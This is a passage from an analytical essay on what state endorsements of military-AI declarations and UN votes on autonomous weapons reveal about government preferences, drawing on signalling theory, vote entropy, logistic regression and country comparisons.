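The overlap is much smaller as a share of the Irish list. Of the 81 UN members on that list, 42 did not endorse the Pathways, including Brazil, Costa Rica, Mexico, New Zealand and the United States. Still, 48 per cent of the states on the list endorsed the Pathways, compared with 5 per cent of those not on it.

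The two lists and the V-Dem ratings cover nearly the same countries, so the two claims can be tested against each other. Each cell in the next table gives the share of states that endorsed the Pathways to Action.

| Regime type, 2025 | On the 2022 explosive weapons list | Not on that list |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 33 of 51 (65%) | 3 of 34 (9%) |
| Autocracies | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 65 (5%) |

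Both regime type and humanitarian commitments are associated with endorsement, but the association with humanitarian commitments is stronger. Among states that had not endorsed the earlier Irish declaration, democracies were barely more likely than autocracies to endorse the REAIM text. They were also less likely to endorse it than autocracies that had endorsed the Irish declaration. Regime type makes a large difference only among states that had endorsed the Irish declaration.

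However, the earlier list may measure something other than humanitarian commitment. Some governments may simply sign declarations readily, or have enough diplomats to attend the conferences where states launch them. The list also contains nearly all of Western Europe, so it partly reflects a diplomatic bloc. Only a comparison that holds alliances fixed can separate the effect of humanitarian commitment from that of bloc membership.

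Sponsorship of the autonomous weapons draft is a stricter test, because it requires a government to support a text that might lead to binding rules. Of the 21 sponsors listed in October 2025, 16 (about 76 per cent) were on the explosive weapons list, compared with 42 per cent of all UN members. Only six of the 21 endorsed the Pathways to Action, so a strong humanitarian record predicts support for limits on autonomous weapons better than it predicts endorsement of principles for using military AI.

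### Autocracies that endorsed

The nine autocracies on Spain's list are Albania, Georgia, Hungary, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, Türkiye and Ukraine. Four of them (Morocco, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine) score lower on the Liberal Democracy Index than India, which did not endorse. Türkiye's score is 0.11, and Denmark's, the highest in the world, is 0.88.

Six of the nine had endorsed the 2022 explosive weapons declaration, so the humanitarian claim can partly account for them. Morocco, one of the six, is the only closed autocracy among the endorsers and has joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. This suggests that its government is comfortable with political promises but wary of legal ones.

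Pakistan and Singapore fit neither claim. V-Dem rates both as electoral autocracies, both are outside the two treaties, and neither was on the Irish list. Singapore's role as a co-host of the Seoul summit probably explains its endorsement better than its courts or parliament do, since a government that helps write a series of texts has an interest in their success. Pakistan has no such role, and its rivalry with India is a more likely motive than its regime type.

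## The view that a non-binding endorsement reveals little

Pakistan voted for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2025, and endorsed the Pathways to Action in 2026. None of these acts obliged it to change its weapons, budget or laws. Sceptics argue that a government could have done the same whether it favoured or opposed binding rules. If so, alliances, capability and regime type may explain which governments take such non-binding steps, but not what those governments want.

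### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when it requires no sacrifice to send and commits the sender to nothing. Cheap talk can still be informative if the sender and the listener want the same thing. Two captains who both want to avoid a collision have no reason to lie about which way they will turn. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such messages convey less as the two sides' interests diverge, and eventually convey nothing. Cheap talk is less likely to be informative in arms control because a government gains when rivals believe it is restrained, whether or not it is.

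Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all governments would accept a binding rule on military AI. If 95 per cent of these willing governments and 85 per cent of the unwilling ones vote for a mild resolution, the share of yes voters that would accept a binding rule is 0.475/(0.475 + 0.425), or 53 per cent. Learning that a government voted yes therefore raises an observer's estimate that it would accept a binding rule only from 50 per cent to 53. If supporters instead had to admit foreign inspectors, and 60 per cent of willing governments and 5 per cent of unwilling ones agreed, the share of supporters that would accept a binding rule would be 0.30/(0.30 + 0.025), or 92 per cent.

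A signal is therefore informative when an insincere government would lose more by sending it than a sincere one would. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader ties hands by creating a later penalty for breaking the government's word, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish it for abandoning. A leader sinks costs by taking an immediate loss, whatever happens next, for example by moving troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

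Endorsing a declaration on military AI does little to sink costs or tie hands. Announcing an endorsement costs a government almost nothing. It ties the government's hands only if people at home would notice a broken promise and could punish it, and probably few voters have heard of the REAIM summits. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the Seoul document, which gives no guidance on implementation and came with no commitment of resources. It suggests that each co-host could lead a working group and that endorsing states could help pay for an expert commission. Either step would sink a cost, so a list of the governments that took one would be better evidence of state preferences than the list of endorsements.

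### Agreements that ask for nothing new

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a related argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states often comply because a treaty requires roughly what they would have done without it, so other scholars were wrong to infer that enforcement matters little from the fact that states comply with most of their treaties. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. If a treaty limits each member to 100 missiles and no member planned to build more than 80, perfect compliance shows nothing about the members' willingness to disarm.

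The argument applies even more strongly to texts without legal force. Several measures in the Political Declaration restate rules that the Pentagon and NATO already had. The Seoul document encourages legal reviews of military AI, but RSIS notes that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its parties to review new weapons. The clause adds almost nothing for a party that carries out these reviews. RSIS also notes that only a few countries have the capacity to conduct them. Following the clause could therefore require little change from the Netherlands and a lot from a poorer state, but their endorsements look identical on the list.

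Sponsors make endorsements even less revealing because they want large majorities. Before a vote, they find out what reluctant governments object to and soften it. When India explained its yes vote on autonomous weapons in 2025, its delegate thanked the sponsors for trying to accommodate its concerns (United Nations, *First Committee, 26th plenary meeting*, 2025, automatic transcript). A large majority may therefore reflect the sponsors' skill at drafting rather than how much governments agree.

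### Measuring what a vote can tell

Information theory offers a way to put a number on the sceptics' point. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂(p), measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a probability of one half and a surprise of one bit. A near-certain event has a surprise close to zero, because learning that it happened teaches an observer almost nothing. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes. For an act with two outcomes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is:

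H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

In the First Committee's 2023 vote on autonomous weapons, 164 states voted yes and 13 voted no or abstained, so the share voting yes was 164/177, or 0.927. A yes vote carried 0.11 bits of information, and any other vote carried 3.77 bits. The average, weighted by how often each occurred, was 0.927 × 0.11 + 0.073 × 3.77, or about 0.38 bits per state.

| Act | Split | Entropy per state |
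|---|---|---|
| Committee vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 yes, 13 no or abstaining | 0.38 bits |
| Pathways to Action, Spain's later list | 45 endorsers, 148 other UN members | 0.78 bits |
| An even split, for comparison | Half and half | 1 bit |

The record has an entropy of 0.38 bits per state, so on average it can provide at most that much information about anything else, including what governments would accept in a treaty. Separating the five no votes from the eight abstentions raises this limit only to 0.45 bits.

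The endorsement list can hold about twice as much information as the vote, but not all of it concerns preferences. When the A Coruña summit closed, 35 states had endorsed and 85 had attended. If all 85 are UN members and only attending states had signed by then, the list has an entropy of 0.68 bits per UN member. An observer who already knew which states attended would know that the other 108 had not endorsed, and would learn from the list only about the 85. That information averages 0.43 bits over all 193 members. The remaining 0.25 bits, more than a third of the total, show only which states attended.

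### Why a name is missing

A state can be missing from a list of endorsers for at least four reasons:

- It did not attend. This accounts for 108 of the 158 UN members missing when the A Coruña summit closed.
- Its delegates had no instructions. Diplomats usually need approval from their capital, and a ministry without a policy on military AI may not give it in time. Ten states joined Spain's list after the summit, and some of them may simply have needed longer.
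- It disliked the forum. Russia told the First Committee that the summits were not inclusive enough, and it had not been invited to Seoul.
- It disliked the text, for example because the steps it proposed were too concrete.

Not endorsing a declaration may reveal little about a state's preferences, as Southeast Asia shows. Singapore hosted a regional consultation before the Seoul summit, but by January 2025 only Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore had endorsed the summit's document, according to RSIS. Ten months later, all 11 countries in the region voted for the United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, which is closer to binding rules than the Seoul document. Opposition to any limits on military AI is therefore unlikely to explain why the other eight had not endorsed the Seoul document.

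Counting only the states that attended reduces the ambiguity. The share of them that endorsed fell from 64 per cent in Seoul to 41 per cent at the close in A Coruña, 17 months later, and would have reached only 53 per cent even if all ten late endorsers had attended. If endorsements were pure ritual, the share should have stayed about the same. The percentages cannot show whether it fell because of the text, the politics around it or the mix of governments that came.

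### The reasons governments give

Explanations of vote don't bind states either, but they are more specific than the votes. In 2025 several governments that withheld support from the autonomous weapons resolution, or parts of it, objected to the forum or the definition, not to limits as such. The table uses the 6 November transcript and, for Iran, the United Nations' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025), held two days earlier.

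| State | Vote on the whole text, 2025 | Main objections | Position on a binding instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | The text drops the word "lethal" and so widens the subject; the Geneva talks should not be disrupted | Wants one, once states agree on the weapons' defining characteristics |
| India | Yes | Human rights law is outside the committee's remit | Wants the Geneva group to proceed without prejudging the result |
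| Iran | Abstained | The definition is unclear and too broad; Geneva is the right forum | None given |
| Israel | No | The wording hints that the Geneva talks will lead to a legal framework | Says that such a step is outside the group's mandate |
| Russia | No | The text tries to settle the outcome of the Geneva talks in advance | Opposes any new law |

China and Russia took opposite positions on a treaty in their speeches, although China's abstention and Russia's no vote look like weaker and stronger forms of the same opposition. If China's delegate meant what he said, it would be wrong to count China as an opponent of binding rules because it withheld support. However, China promised to negotiate a treaty only after states agree on the definition, which they have argued about for more than a decade. A government that wanted no treaty could safely make the same promise.

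One way to test a government's objection to a forum is to check whether it supports stronger rules in the forum it prefers. Russia fails this test because it calls Geneva the only suitable place for discussion but also opposes a binding instrument there. Iran's preference for Geneva is also hard to take at face value because Iran has not joined the CCW, as its delegate told the committee in 2023, according to the United Nations. Pakistan passes the test, since in the same 2023 session it argued for keeping the discussions in the Geneva group and said they should aim for international rules in a new protocol.

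India shows that a state can change its vote without changing its stated position. In 2023 its delegate said that the CCW was the appropriate forum, that it balanced military necessity with humanitarian concerns and that a parallel process would duplicate its work. India voted no. In 2025 he repeated the first two points and India voted yes. The text had changed. In 2023 the sponsors asked the Secretary-General to report to the Assembly, which India saw as a second track, whereas the 2025 text called on the Geneva group's members to finish their own work. Nothing in India's speeches suggests that it had warmed to regulation, though someone comparing only the votes might conclude that it had.

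### Replies to the sceptics

The first reply to the sceptics is that a refusal is informative even by their own measure. A yes vote in 2023 had a surprise of only 0.11 bits, but a refusal had 3.77. In the invented example above, a yes raises the estimated chance that a government would accept binding rules from 50 to 53 per cent, while a refusal lowers it to 25. If a gesture requires almost nothing of a government, one that declines to make it must see some disadvantage in it, or want others to notice its refusal.

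The speeches suggest what risk some states see in endorsing. Israel voted no because it thought the wording pointed towards a legal framework, and Russia said the sponsors were trying to start treaty negotiations. Governments that considered UN resolutions meaningless would not argue over a phrase such as "with a view to future negotiations". Israel and Russia seem to expect repeated texts to become standards that others will hold them to. This weakens the claim that endorsement carries no risk, especially for states that such standards would constrain. But the votes of the 164 states that voted yes remain almost as uninformative as before.

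The second reply is that governments sometimes reverse themselves, and if an act is equally easy every year, a government that does so must have had a reason. In 2023, Argentina told the committee that it had voted yes to give the issue visibility, and that it had joined other countries in proposing a CCW protocol with binding prohibitions and regulations. Javier Milei became president that December. Argentina abstained in 2024, and in 2025 it abstained on the whole text and voted against the paragraph on negotiating such rules in the future.

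Even Argentina's reversal on autonomous weapons may reveal little about its preferences on such weapons. In the same 2025 session, it joined Israel and the United States in casting the only votes against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, and it distanced itself from UN language on gender and development. The reversal looks like part of a wider shift in foreign policy. The sceptics are wrong that voting reveals nothing, but in this case the votes mostly reveal diplomatic alignment.

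### What one paragraph vote reveals

The third reply is that votes on single paragraphs separate the parts of a text that everyone accepts from the parts that might lead to further action. The clearest case is operative paragraph 3 of the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, which looked ahead to negotiations. The next table uses United Nations committee roll calls to show how the same states voted on that paragraph and on the whole text.

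| Vote on the whole text | Yes on paragraph 3 | No | Abstained | Did not vote on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 133 | 0 | 8 | 15 | 156 |
| No | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Abstained | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 135 | 5 | 13 | 16 | 169 |

The paragraph got 21 fewer yes votes than the whole text, but that gap overstates the doubt about the paragraph. Fifteen supporters of the resolution did not vote on the paragraph. They include Vanuatu, a co-sponsor, and Kenya, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, so lateness or missing instructions are more likely explanations than opposition. Only eight supporters took part in the vote but did not vote yes, and all except Nepal and Paraguay face a nuclear-armed rival in their region.

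Among the states that voted on it, the paragraph has an entropy of 0.52 bits, a third more than the 0.39 for the resolution as a whole, and the extra information concerns the part of the text closest to a treaty. The split persisted in the full Assembly in December, where the paragraph passed by 138 to 5 with 14 abstentions, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The military AI resolution, which did not look ahead to negotiations, met less resistance. The committee voted separately on 14 of that resolution's paragraphs, and no more than 13 states voted no or abstained on any of them, compared with 18 on paragraph 3.

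A joint statement shows how differently governments can act on the same stated position. Before the vote, the United Kingdom spoke for 15 states, including itself. They supported the call for the Geneva group to finish its work, but insisted that any negotiations take place within the CCW and that nobody prejudge the nature of the outcome. They then voted in four ways:

- Australia, Bulgaria, Canada, Czechia, Estonia, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom voted for paragraph 3 and for the whole text.
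- Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and South Korea abstained on paragraph 3 and voted for the whole text.
- Poland voted for paragraph 3 and abstained on the whole text.
- Türkiye abstained on both.

All 15 of these states backed the joint statement, but they split 13 to two in their final votes. The votes on individual paragraphs explain part of the difference. Poland accepted the paragraphs on international law, on the risks of the weapons and on future negotiations. It abstained on four others. Three concerned the Assembly's own involvement: the preamble's reference to earlier resolutions, its mention of the 2025 consultations in New York, and the decision to put the subject on the next session's agenda. In the fourth, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument. Poland's abstention in 2025 was mainly an objection to the venue, which fits its position in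 2023, when it voted yes but argued that other forums were less suited to the subject than the CCW.

Paragraph votes are also biased, because they happen only when a state requests them. Reaching Critical Will lists Iran, Russia and the United States as the states that requested votes on the 2025 autonomous weapons text. Critics naturally choose paragraphs on which they hope other states will join them. Six of the 17 paragraphs had no separate vote, including one reaffirming that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law and another on the importance of the human role in the use of force. The record therefore gives detailed evidence of where governments disagree about procedure and future negotiations, but much less evidence of which limits on the weapons they would accept.

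## Separating alliance, regime type and capability

Alliances, military capability and regime type each predict, to some degree, which governments endorse the responsible-use declarations. Their effects are hard to separate because many states are allied, well armed and democratic. V-Dem's ratings for 2025 class all but three of NATO's 32 members as democracies, compared with 40 per cent of the other UN members it rates. NATO members also accounted for more than half of world military spending in 2024, by SIPRI's estimates. An endorsement by a rich, well-armed democracy in NATO is therefore consistent with all three explanations and does not help to choose between them. Most of the useful evidence comes from the few states that do not fit this pattern, such as Ireland, Türkiye and China.

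### Four groups on the 2026 list

A stratified comparison groups states that are alike in one respect, then looks for differences between or within the groups. The next table sorts all 193 UN members by whether they belong to the European Union, NATO, both or neither, and shows how many in each group are among the 45 states that Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists as endorsers of the Pathways to Action.

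| Group | UN members | Endorsed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU but not NATO | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| EU and NATO | 23 | 18 | 78% |
| NATO but not EU | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| Neither | 157 | 17 | 11% |

The four EU members without an American defence treaty (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) all endorsed. If governments endorsed mainly out of loyalty to Washington, these four should have been less willing than the 23 members that have one. NATO members outside the EU were much more likely to endorse than states in neither organisation, but the table supports European ties as an explanation at least as well as it supports the alliance. Five of the six endorsers in that group (Albania, Iceland, Norway, Türkiye and the United Kingdom) are European states or EU candidates with close ties to the Union, and only Canada is across the Atlantic.

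Alliances still seem to matter outside Europe. Australia, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand have defence treaties with the United States, and all but Thailand endorsed. Among the other 152 states in neither organisation, 13 (9 per cent) endorsed. Five countries are a small sample, and South Korea may have endorsed partly because it had hosted an earlier summit.

Ties to the host country explain less. Of the 19 UN members besides Spain where Spanish is an official language, only three (Chile, Ecuador and Panama) endorsed. That is 16 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of the other states in neither organisation. Hosting is a better predictor, since all six governments that hosted or co-hosted a summit endorsed the 2026 text. However, governments that offer to host a summit already support its aims, so hosting may reflect their interest rather than cause it.

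The smallest groups cannot support firm conclusions. Five of the 27 EU members did not endorse. If those five had been picked at random, there would be a 42 per cent probability that all of them belonged to NATO. The fact that all four EU members outside NATO endorsed is therefore no evidence that staying outside the alliance made an EU government more willing to do so. EU governments also consult one another, so the four endorsements may reflect fewer than four separate decisions.

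Seven NATO members besides the United States are missing from Spain's list. Six of them, including Estonia and Slovakia, were on the November 2023 list for the American declaration. Poland was not, but Javadi (2024) reports in *European Democratic Multilateralism in Shaping Global Military AI Governance* that every EU member had joined by December. Poland is therefore a weaker exception to the alliance view than its absence in November suggested.

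These seven governments endorsed a text that Washington sponsored but not one that it declined to endorse. One possible reason, offered in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, is that states unsure of their future relations with the United States find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. This would be hardest for small states that depend on American protection. But Bulgaria and Romania, which are also on NATO's eastern side, endorsed both texts.

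### Regime type and capability within the groups

Regime type predicts endorsement of the Pathways mainly outside the two organisations. The next table adds V-Dem's 2025 ratings and omits the 21 small states that V-Dem does not rate, none of which endorsed the Pathways.

| Group | Democracies endorsing | Autocracies endorsing |
|---|---|---|
| In the EU, NATO or both | 25 of 33 (76%) | 3 of 3 |
| In neither | 11 of 52 (21%) | 6 of 84 (7%) |

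Outside the EU and NATO, democracies were still about three times as likely as autocracies to endorse, but the gap was 14 percentage points, compared with 32 among all rated UN members. Part of the larger gap therefore comes from the concentration of democracies in Europe.

Capability has little relation to endorsement inside the two organisations. Three of the four leading developers that belong to at least one of them endorsed, as did 25 of the 32 other members (78 per cent). Outside the organisations, two of six leading developers endorsed, compared with 15 of the 151 other states. South Korea and Ukraine, which both rely on American military support, endorsed, while China, India, Israel and Russia did not. On this list, a developer's capability seems to matter less than which country it depends on.

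### Logistic regression

Tables like these become unmanageable as the number of factors grows. Three yes-or-no factors produce eight groups, and many of those groups would be nearly empty. Political scientists usually turn to logistic regression, which estimates the link between each factor and a yes-or-no outcome while holding the other factors constant. With two factors, the formula is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁·NATO + b₂·EU

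- p is the probability that a state endorses.
- NATO and EU each equal 1 for a member and 0 for any other state.
- b₀ sets the starting point for a state in neither organisation.
- b₁ and b₂ measure how much each membership raises or lowers the result.

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds, and the logistic function used in the ideal-point model converts it back to a probability. Software finds the values of b that make the observed list of endorsers most probable. e^b₁ is the odds ratio for NATO members compared with non-members of the same EU status.

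Fitting the model to the four groups above gives b₀ = −1.99, b₁ = 1.80 and b₂ = 2.06. The odds ratios are 6.0 for NATO and 7.8 for the EU. The simple comparison of NATO members with everyone else gave an odds ratio of 20, so the overlap with the EU accounts for much of that gap. An EU member outside NATO has log odds of −1.99 + 2.06 = 0.07, or a 52 per cent chance of endorsing.

The model fits badly. It predicts endorsement by 87 per cent of states in both NATO and the EU (the true share was 78 per cent), 45 per cent of those only in NATO (67 per cent) and 52 per cent of those only in the EU (100 per cent). The model adds the effects of the two memberships together, but belonging to a second organisation seems to have made no difference to a state that already belonged to one.

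A third term, b₃·NATO·EU, would let the effect of one membership depend on the other. The model would then have four numbers to describe four groups, so it would reproduce the table. All four EU members outside NATO endorsed, which makes their odds 4 to 0, so the software would keep raising b₂ without ever reaching a best value. Statisticians call this problem separation. Some methods pull such estimates back towards zero, but the result would still depend on four countries.

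Small changes in which states endorsed can reverse the ranking of the factors. If Cyprus and Malta had not endorsed, the odds ratio for EU membership in the two-factor model would fall from 7.8 to 3.3 and the ratio for NATO membership would rise from 6.0 to 10.6, so NATO membership would appear to matter more.

The 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, running from about 2 to 20 for NATO and from about 2 to 30 for the EU. Both lie above 1, so each membership is associated with endorsement even after allowing for the other. The intervals overlap almost completely, so the list cannot show which membership matters more. They are also calculated as if every state decided independently. EU members did not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

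An old rule of thumb is that a model needs about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each factor it includes. By that rule, a model of Spain's list, which has 45 endorsers, can include four factors. A model of the 2025 Assembly vote on autonomous weapons, in which 13 states voted no or abstained, can include one. Pooling several lists and votes would add observations but much less information, because one state's decisions, such as Ireland's on five texts, are not independent of each other.

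Regression also can't correct for what it leaves out, such as which 85 states attended the A Coruña summit.

### Rosendorf's study and later research

Ondřej Rosendorf's *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021), in *Contemporary Security Policy*, considers these factors together to explain which states supported an earlier and more demanding proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons before armies adopted them. About 30 states supported a ban at the time. Rosendorf proposes that states favour preventive arms control when they lack either the capacity or the incentive to develop a new weapon, because they give up little under a ban while it restrains states that would gain from the weapon.

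He tested this on cross-sectional data, which record each state's position at a single point in time. States with greater financial and technological capacities were less likely to support a ban. States with a strong humanitarian orientation were more likely to support one, as were states with long involvement in particular arms control regimes. Unexpectedly, democracies and autocracies were both less likely to support a ban than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two.

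A model with one coefficient for democracy could miss this last result, because it assumes that each step towards democracy moves support in the same direction. It could show no effect when support peaks in the middle, so researchers have to use separate categories or add a squared term. On Spain's list, by contrast, the share of states endorsing rises steadily from 3 per cent of closed autocracies to 70 per cent of liberal democracies. Regime type therefore seems to relate differently to support for a ban than to support for a declaration on responsible use.

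Rosendorf concluded that Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States would be very hard to win over if campaigners kept insisting on prohibition. Russia has since opposed every autonomous weapons resolution, but South Korea voted for all of the first three and the United States for two of them, although neither supports a ban. Capacity predicted positions on a ban better than it predicted votes on these milder texts.

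The study has limits beyond its date. It covers one point in time, so it cannot show whether a state would change its position after acquiring drones. If the outcome is coded only as support or no support, the rule of thumb of about ten supporters per factor means that 30 supporters are enough to test about three factors, and the study discusses five. Past involvement in arms control may also reflect the same disposition as support for a new ban, in which case it predicts that support without explaining it. By April 2025, 129 states supported a binding instrument, according to *The Political Landscape*, and the factors that distinguished the first 30 may not distinguish later supporters.

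Researchers also disagree about the role of socialisation, the process by which states adopt the norms of the groups they join. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (2023) argues that global socialisation cannot adequately explain which states ratify treaties on inhumane conventional weapons, or why some ratify late. However, ratification creates legal duties, unlike stating a position on a ban, so socialisation could still influence governments' stated positions more than their decisions to ratify.

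No one seems to have published a comparable regression of the REAIM lists or the Political Declaration. Later quantitative research covers arms control in general, and its data end before the first AI texts. Tobias Risse's study of votes up to 2016, as summarised by Peace Research Center Prague, found that democracies were more supportive of conventional arms control. Rosendorf found that democracies were less supportive than mixed regimes of a ban on autonomous weapons. The two results are compatible, since most UN resolutions on conventional arms require less of a state than a ban on a weapon it may soon want.

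*Interstate rivalry, major power status, and state support for arms control* considers rivalry with a major power, a factor that all three views neglect. It argues that major powers can shape negotiations so that a treaty restricts their rivals more than themselves. For a smaller state with a major-power rival, the costs of arms control therefore tend to exceed the benefits. When both rivals are major powers, the costs and benefits both rise, so the rivalry makes little difference to their support. Using data on UN votes, the paper finds the expected negative relationship between having a major-power rival and smaller states' support for arms control.

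The threat from Russia fits the 2024 abstentions on autonomous weapons by Ukraine and five eastern NATO members better than alliance, regime type or capability does. The six countries' arsenals and levels of democracy vary widely, but all have reason to fear Russia. Finland and Norway voted yes, however, so this is only a tendency.

Speeches give another way to check whether a single scale of preferences is enough. Finke and Risse (2024), in *Multidimensional conflicts over disarmament and international security*, analysed all 13,773 speeches that states made in the First Committee between 1993 and 2019. They worked in three steps:

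1. A topic model grouped words that tend to occur together, producing eight topics, such as nuclear weapons and landmines.
2. An algorithm called Wordfish placed each state on a line for each topic according to how often it used particular words. On landmines, words such as "survivor" mark one end and words such as "troop" the other.
3. Principal component analysis, a method for compressing many measures into a few, reduced the positions to two main dimensions.

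One dimension covers conventional weapons and runs from security interests to humanitarian concerns. The other covers weapons of mass destruction and new technologies, and separates defenders of the existing order from its challengers. Alliances match states' positions on only one of these dimensions. On nuclear weapons, the five permanent members of the Security Council and their allies are at the opposite end from states such as Venezuela and Vietnam. On landmines, Russia, Syria and the United States are on the same side as France, Germany and the United Kingdom, some because they oppose stricter rules and others because mines do not affect them.

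A measure of closeness to Washington might therefore predict votes on nuclear command but not on autonomous weapons. Military AI could belong to either dimension, depending on whether governments see it as a weapon that harms civilians or as a new technology that shifts the balance of power. The speeches end in 2019, so they cannot settle which. Finke and Risse also caution that votes are poor evidence of differences within disciplined groups, a problem that applies to the EU members on Spain's list.

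### Cases where the factors diverge

Looking at individual countries can separate alliance loyalty from other motives, which a regression on so few cases cannot do. Austria, Ireland, Malta and Switzerland, all neutral democracies without NATO's guarantee, endorsed the Pathways to Action and sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. Only eight states did both, and Belgium is the only NATO member among them. The four neutral states' humanitarian record can explain their endorsements, but loyalty to an alliance cannot.

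A humanitarian record did not lead to endorsement everywhere. Costa Rica and New Zealand are also democracies that sponsored the 2025 resolution, but neither endorsed the Pathways. New Zealand had joined the American declaration by March 2024, so it had no general objection to texts of this kind. The four neutral states are surrounded by governments that endorsed, and officials in Dublin or Bern were a short flight from A Coruña. Geography and diplomatic routine may explain the difference better than views on military AI.

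Albania, Hungary and Türkiye help separate the effects of alliance and regime type, because all three belong to NATO and V-Dem rates them as autocracies. They endorsed both the Political Declaration and the Pathways, so membership outweighed regime type in each case. Türkiye's record also reflects both alliance and capability. It endorsed the declarations along with most of its allies but abstained in all three years' votes on autonomous weapons, which its industry exports. NATO membership cannot explain its abstentions, because most allies voted yes.

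China is an armed autocracy outside the American alliance system, so all three views would predict that it stays away from Western-sponsored texts, but Reuters reported that it endorsed the Call to Action in 2023. The launch of the American declaration at the same summit surprised the organisers, according to the European Leadership Network's *What does global military AI governance need*, and the Call to Action apparently avoided mentioning the declaration, partly to keep China's support. China's regime and military ambitions changed little before it declined the 2024 text, so something about the process or the wording must have made the difference. The organisers' caution suggests that they expected any link to Washington to matter to China.

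India and Pakistan are close to a controlled comparison. V-Dem rates both as electoral autocracies, both have nuclear weapons, and neither has a mutual defence treaty with the United States. Pakistan endorsed the Pathways and India did not. India's much larger arms programme could explain the difference, as could its habit of avoiding texts drafted by small groups of states.

South Korea and Israel are also alike on the main factors. Both are democracies that have advanced arms industries and depend on American support, although only South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States. South Korea has endorsed the declarations and helped to write several of the texts, while Israel has endorsed neither and voted against both resolutions in 2025. Israel was fighting a war in which its use of AI to select targets had drawn wide criticism, and South Korea was at peace. Alliance, regime type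 and capability are lasting features of a state, so they do not account for this kind of difference.

### Which factor predicts which text

The strongest single predictor is different for each type of text. The next table gives it for each type, based on the groups above and the comparisons in earlier sections.

| Text or act | Best single predictor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Membership of NATO or the EU | 33 of 35 members other than the United States endorsed, against 11 of 157 other states |
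| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Membership of the EU or NATO | 28 of 36 endorsed, against 17 of 157 |
| Military AI resolution, 2025 | None is reliable | Only ten states withheld support, and they share little |
| Autonomous weapons resolutions, 2024 and 2025 | Capability | Developers were about ten times as likely to withhold support |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Possession of nuclear weapons | Six of nine possessors voted no, against three of 184 other states |
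| Sponsoring the 2025 autonomous weapons draft | Humanitarian record | 16 of the 21 sponsors listed in October had endorsed the 2022 explosive weapons declaration |

NATO membership predicts support for the declarations well but support for the autonomous weapons resolutions poorly. In the UN General Assembly's 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, six of the 32 NATO members (19 per cent) abstained, whereas 12 of the 161 other states (7 per cent) abstained or voted no. A year later the shares were 9 and 6 per cent. An index that combined endorsements and votes into one score of "support for governing military AI" would therefore mix two kinds of behaviour with different causes.

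RSIS (2026) calls endorsement of the Pathways a barometer of how far states support limits on military AI. The West African record is evidence against this. *The Political Landscape* reports that the Economic Community of West African States affirmed its united support for negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons at a conference Sierra Leone hosted in April 2024. Only two of the bloc's 12 current members, Ghana and Senegal, are on Spain's list. Sierra Leone is not, although it was a main sponsor of the 2025 resolution.

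## What happened when the United States changed its position

Two allies may vote alike because the smaller copies the larger or because both want the same thing, and comparing states at a single moment cannot show which. This is easier to tell when the larger ally changes its position and the smaller one has to decide what to do. The United States supported every 2023 and 2024 text on military AI and autonomous weapons in the table below. In the 13 months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, his administration voted against three UN resolutions and declined to endorse the new summit document.

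| Date | Text | American position |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM Call to Action | Endorsed |
| February 2023 | Political Declaration | Launched it, and had 45 other endorsers by late November |
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons 78/241 | Yes |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action | Endorsed |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons 79/62 | Yes |
| 2024 | Military AI 79/239 | Yes |
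| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons 80/57 | No |
| December 2025 | Military AI 80/58 | No |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command 80/23 | No |
| February 2026 | REAIM Pathways to Action | Did not endorse |

The First Committee approved a fourth text on autonomous weapons in its 2026 session. Stop Killer Robots reports 163 votes in favor, but that total does not show how the United States voted. According to CNA, the United States was still resisting firm commitments at the CCW review conference that November.

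### The reasons Washington gave

The American delegate explained the vote against the military AI resolution in the First Committee on 6 November 2025. According to UN Transcripts, the delegate said that the Trump administration would reject any UN attempt to assert control over AI. The delegate argued that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology and over American forces, and that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegate also rejected two paragraphs that applied human rights law to military AI.

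The last objection cannot explain the no vote by itself, because India objected to the same two paragraphs for the same reason but abstained on them and voted for the resolution. Fear of a governance regime is a better explanation. The resolution created only three days of informal talks, but their agenda included "existing and emerging normative proposals and next steps", which gave a government determined to avoid new rules some reason for concern.

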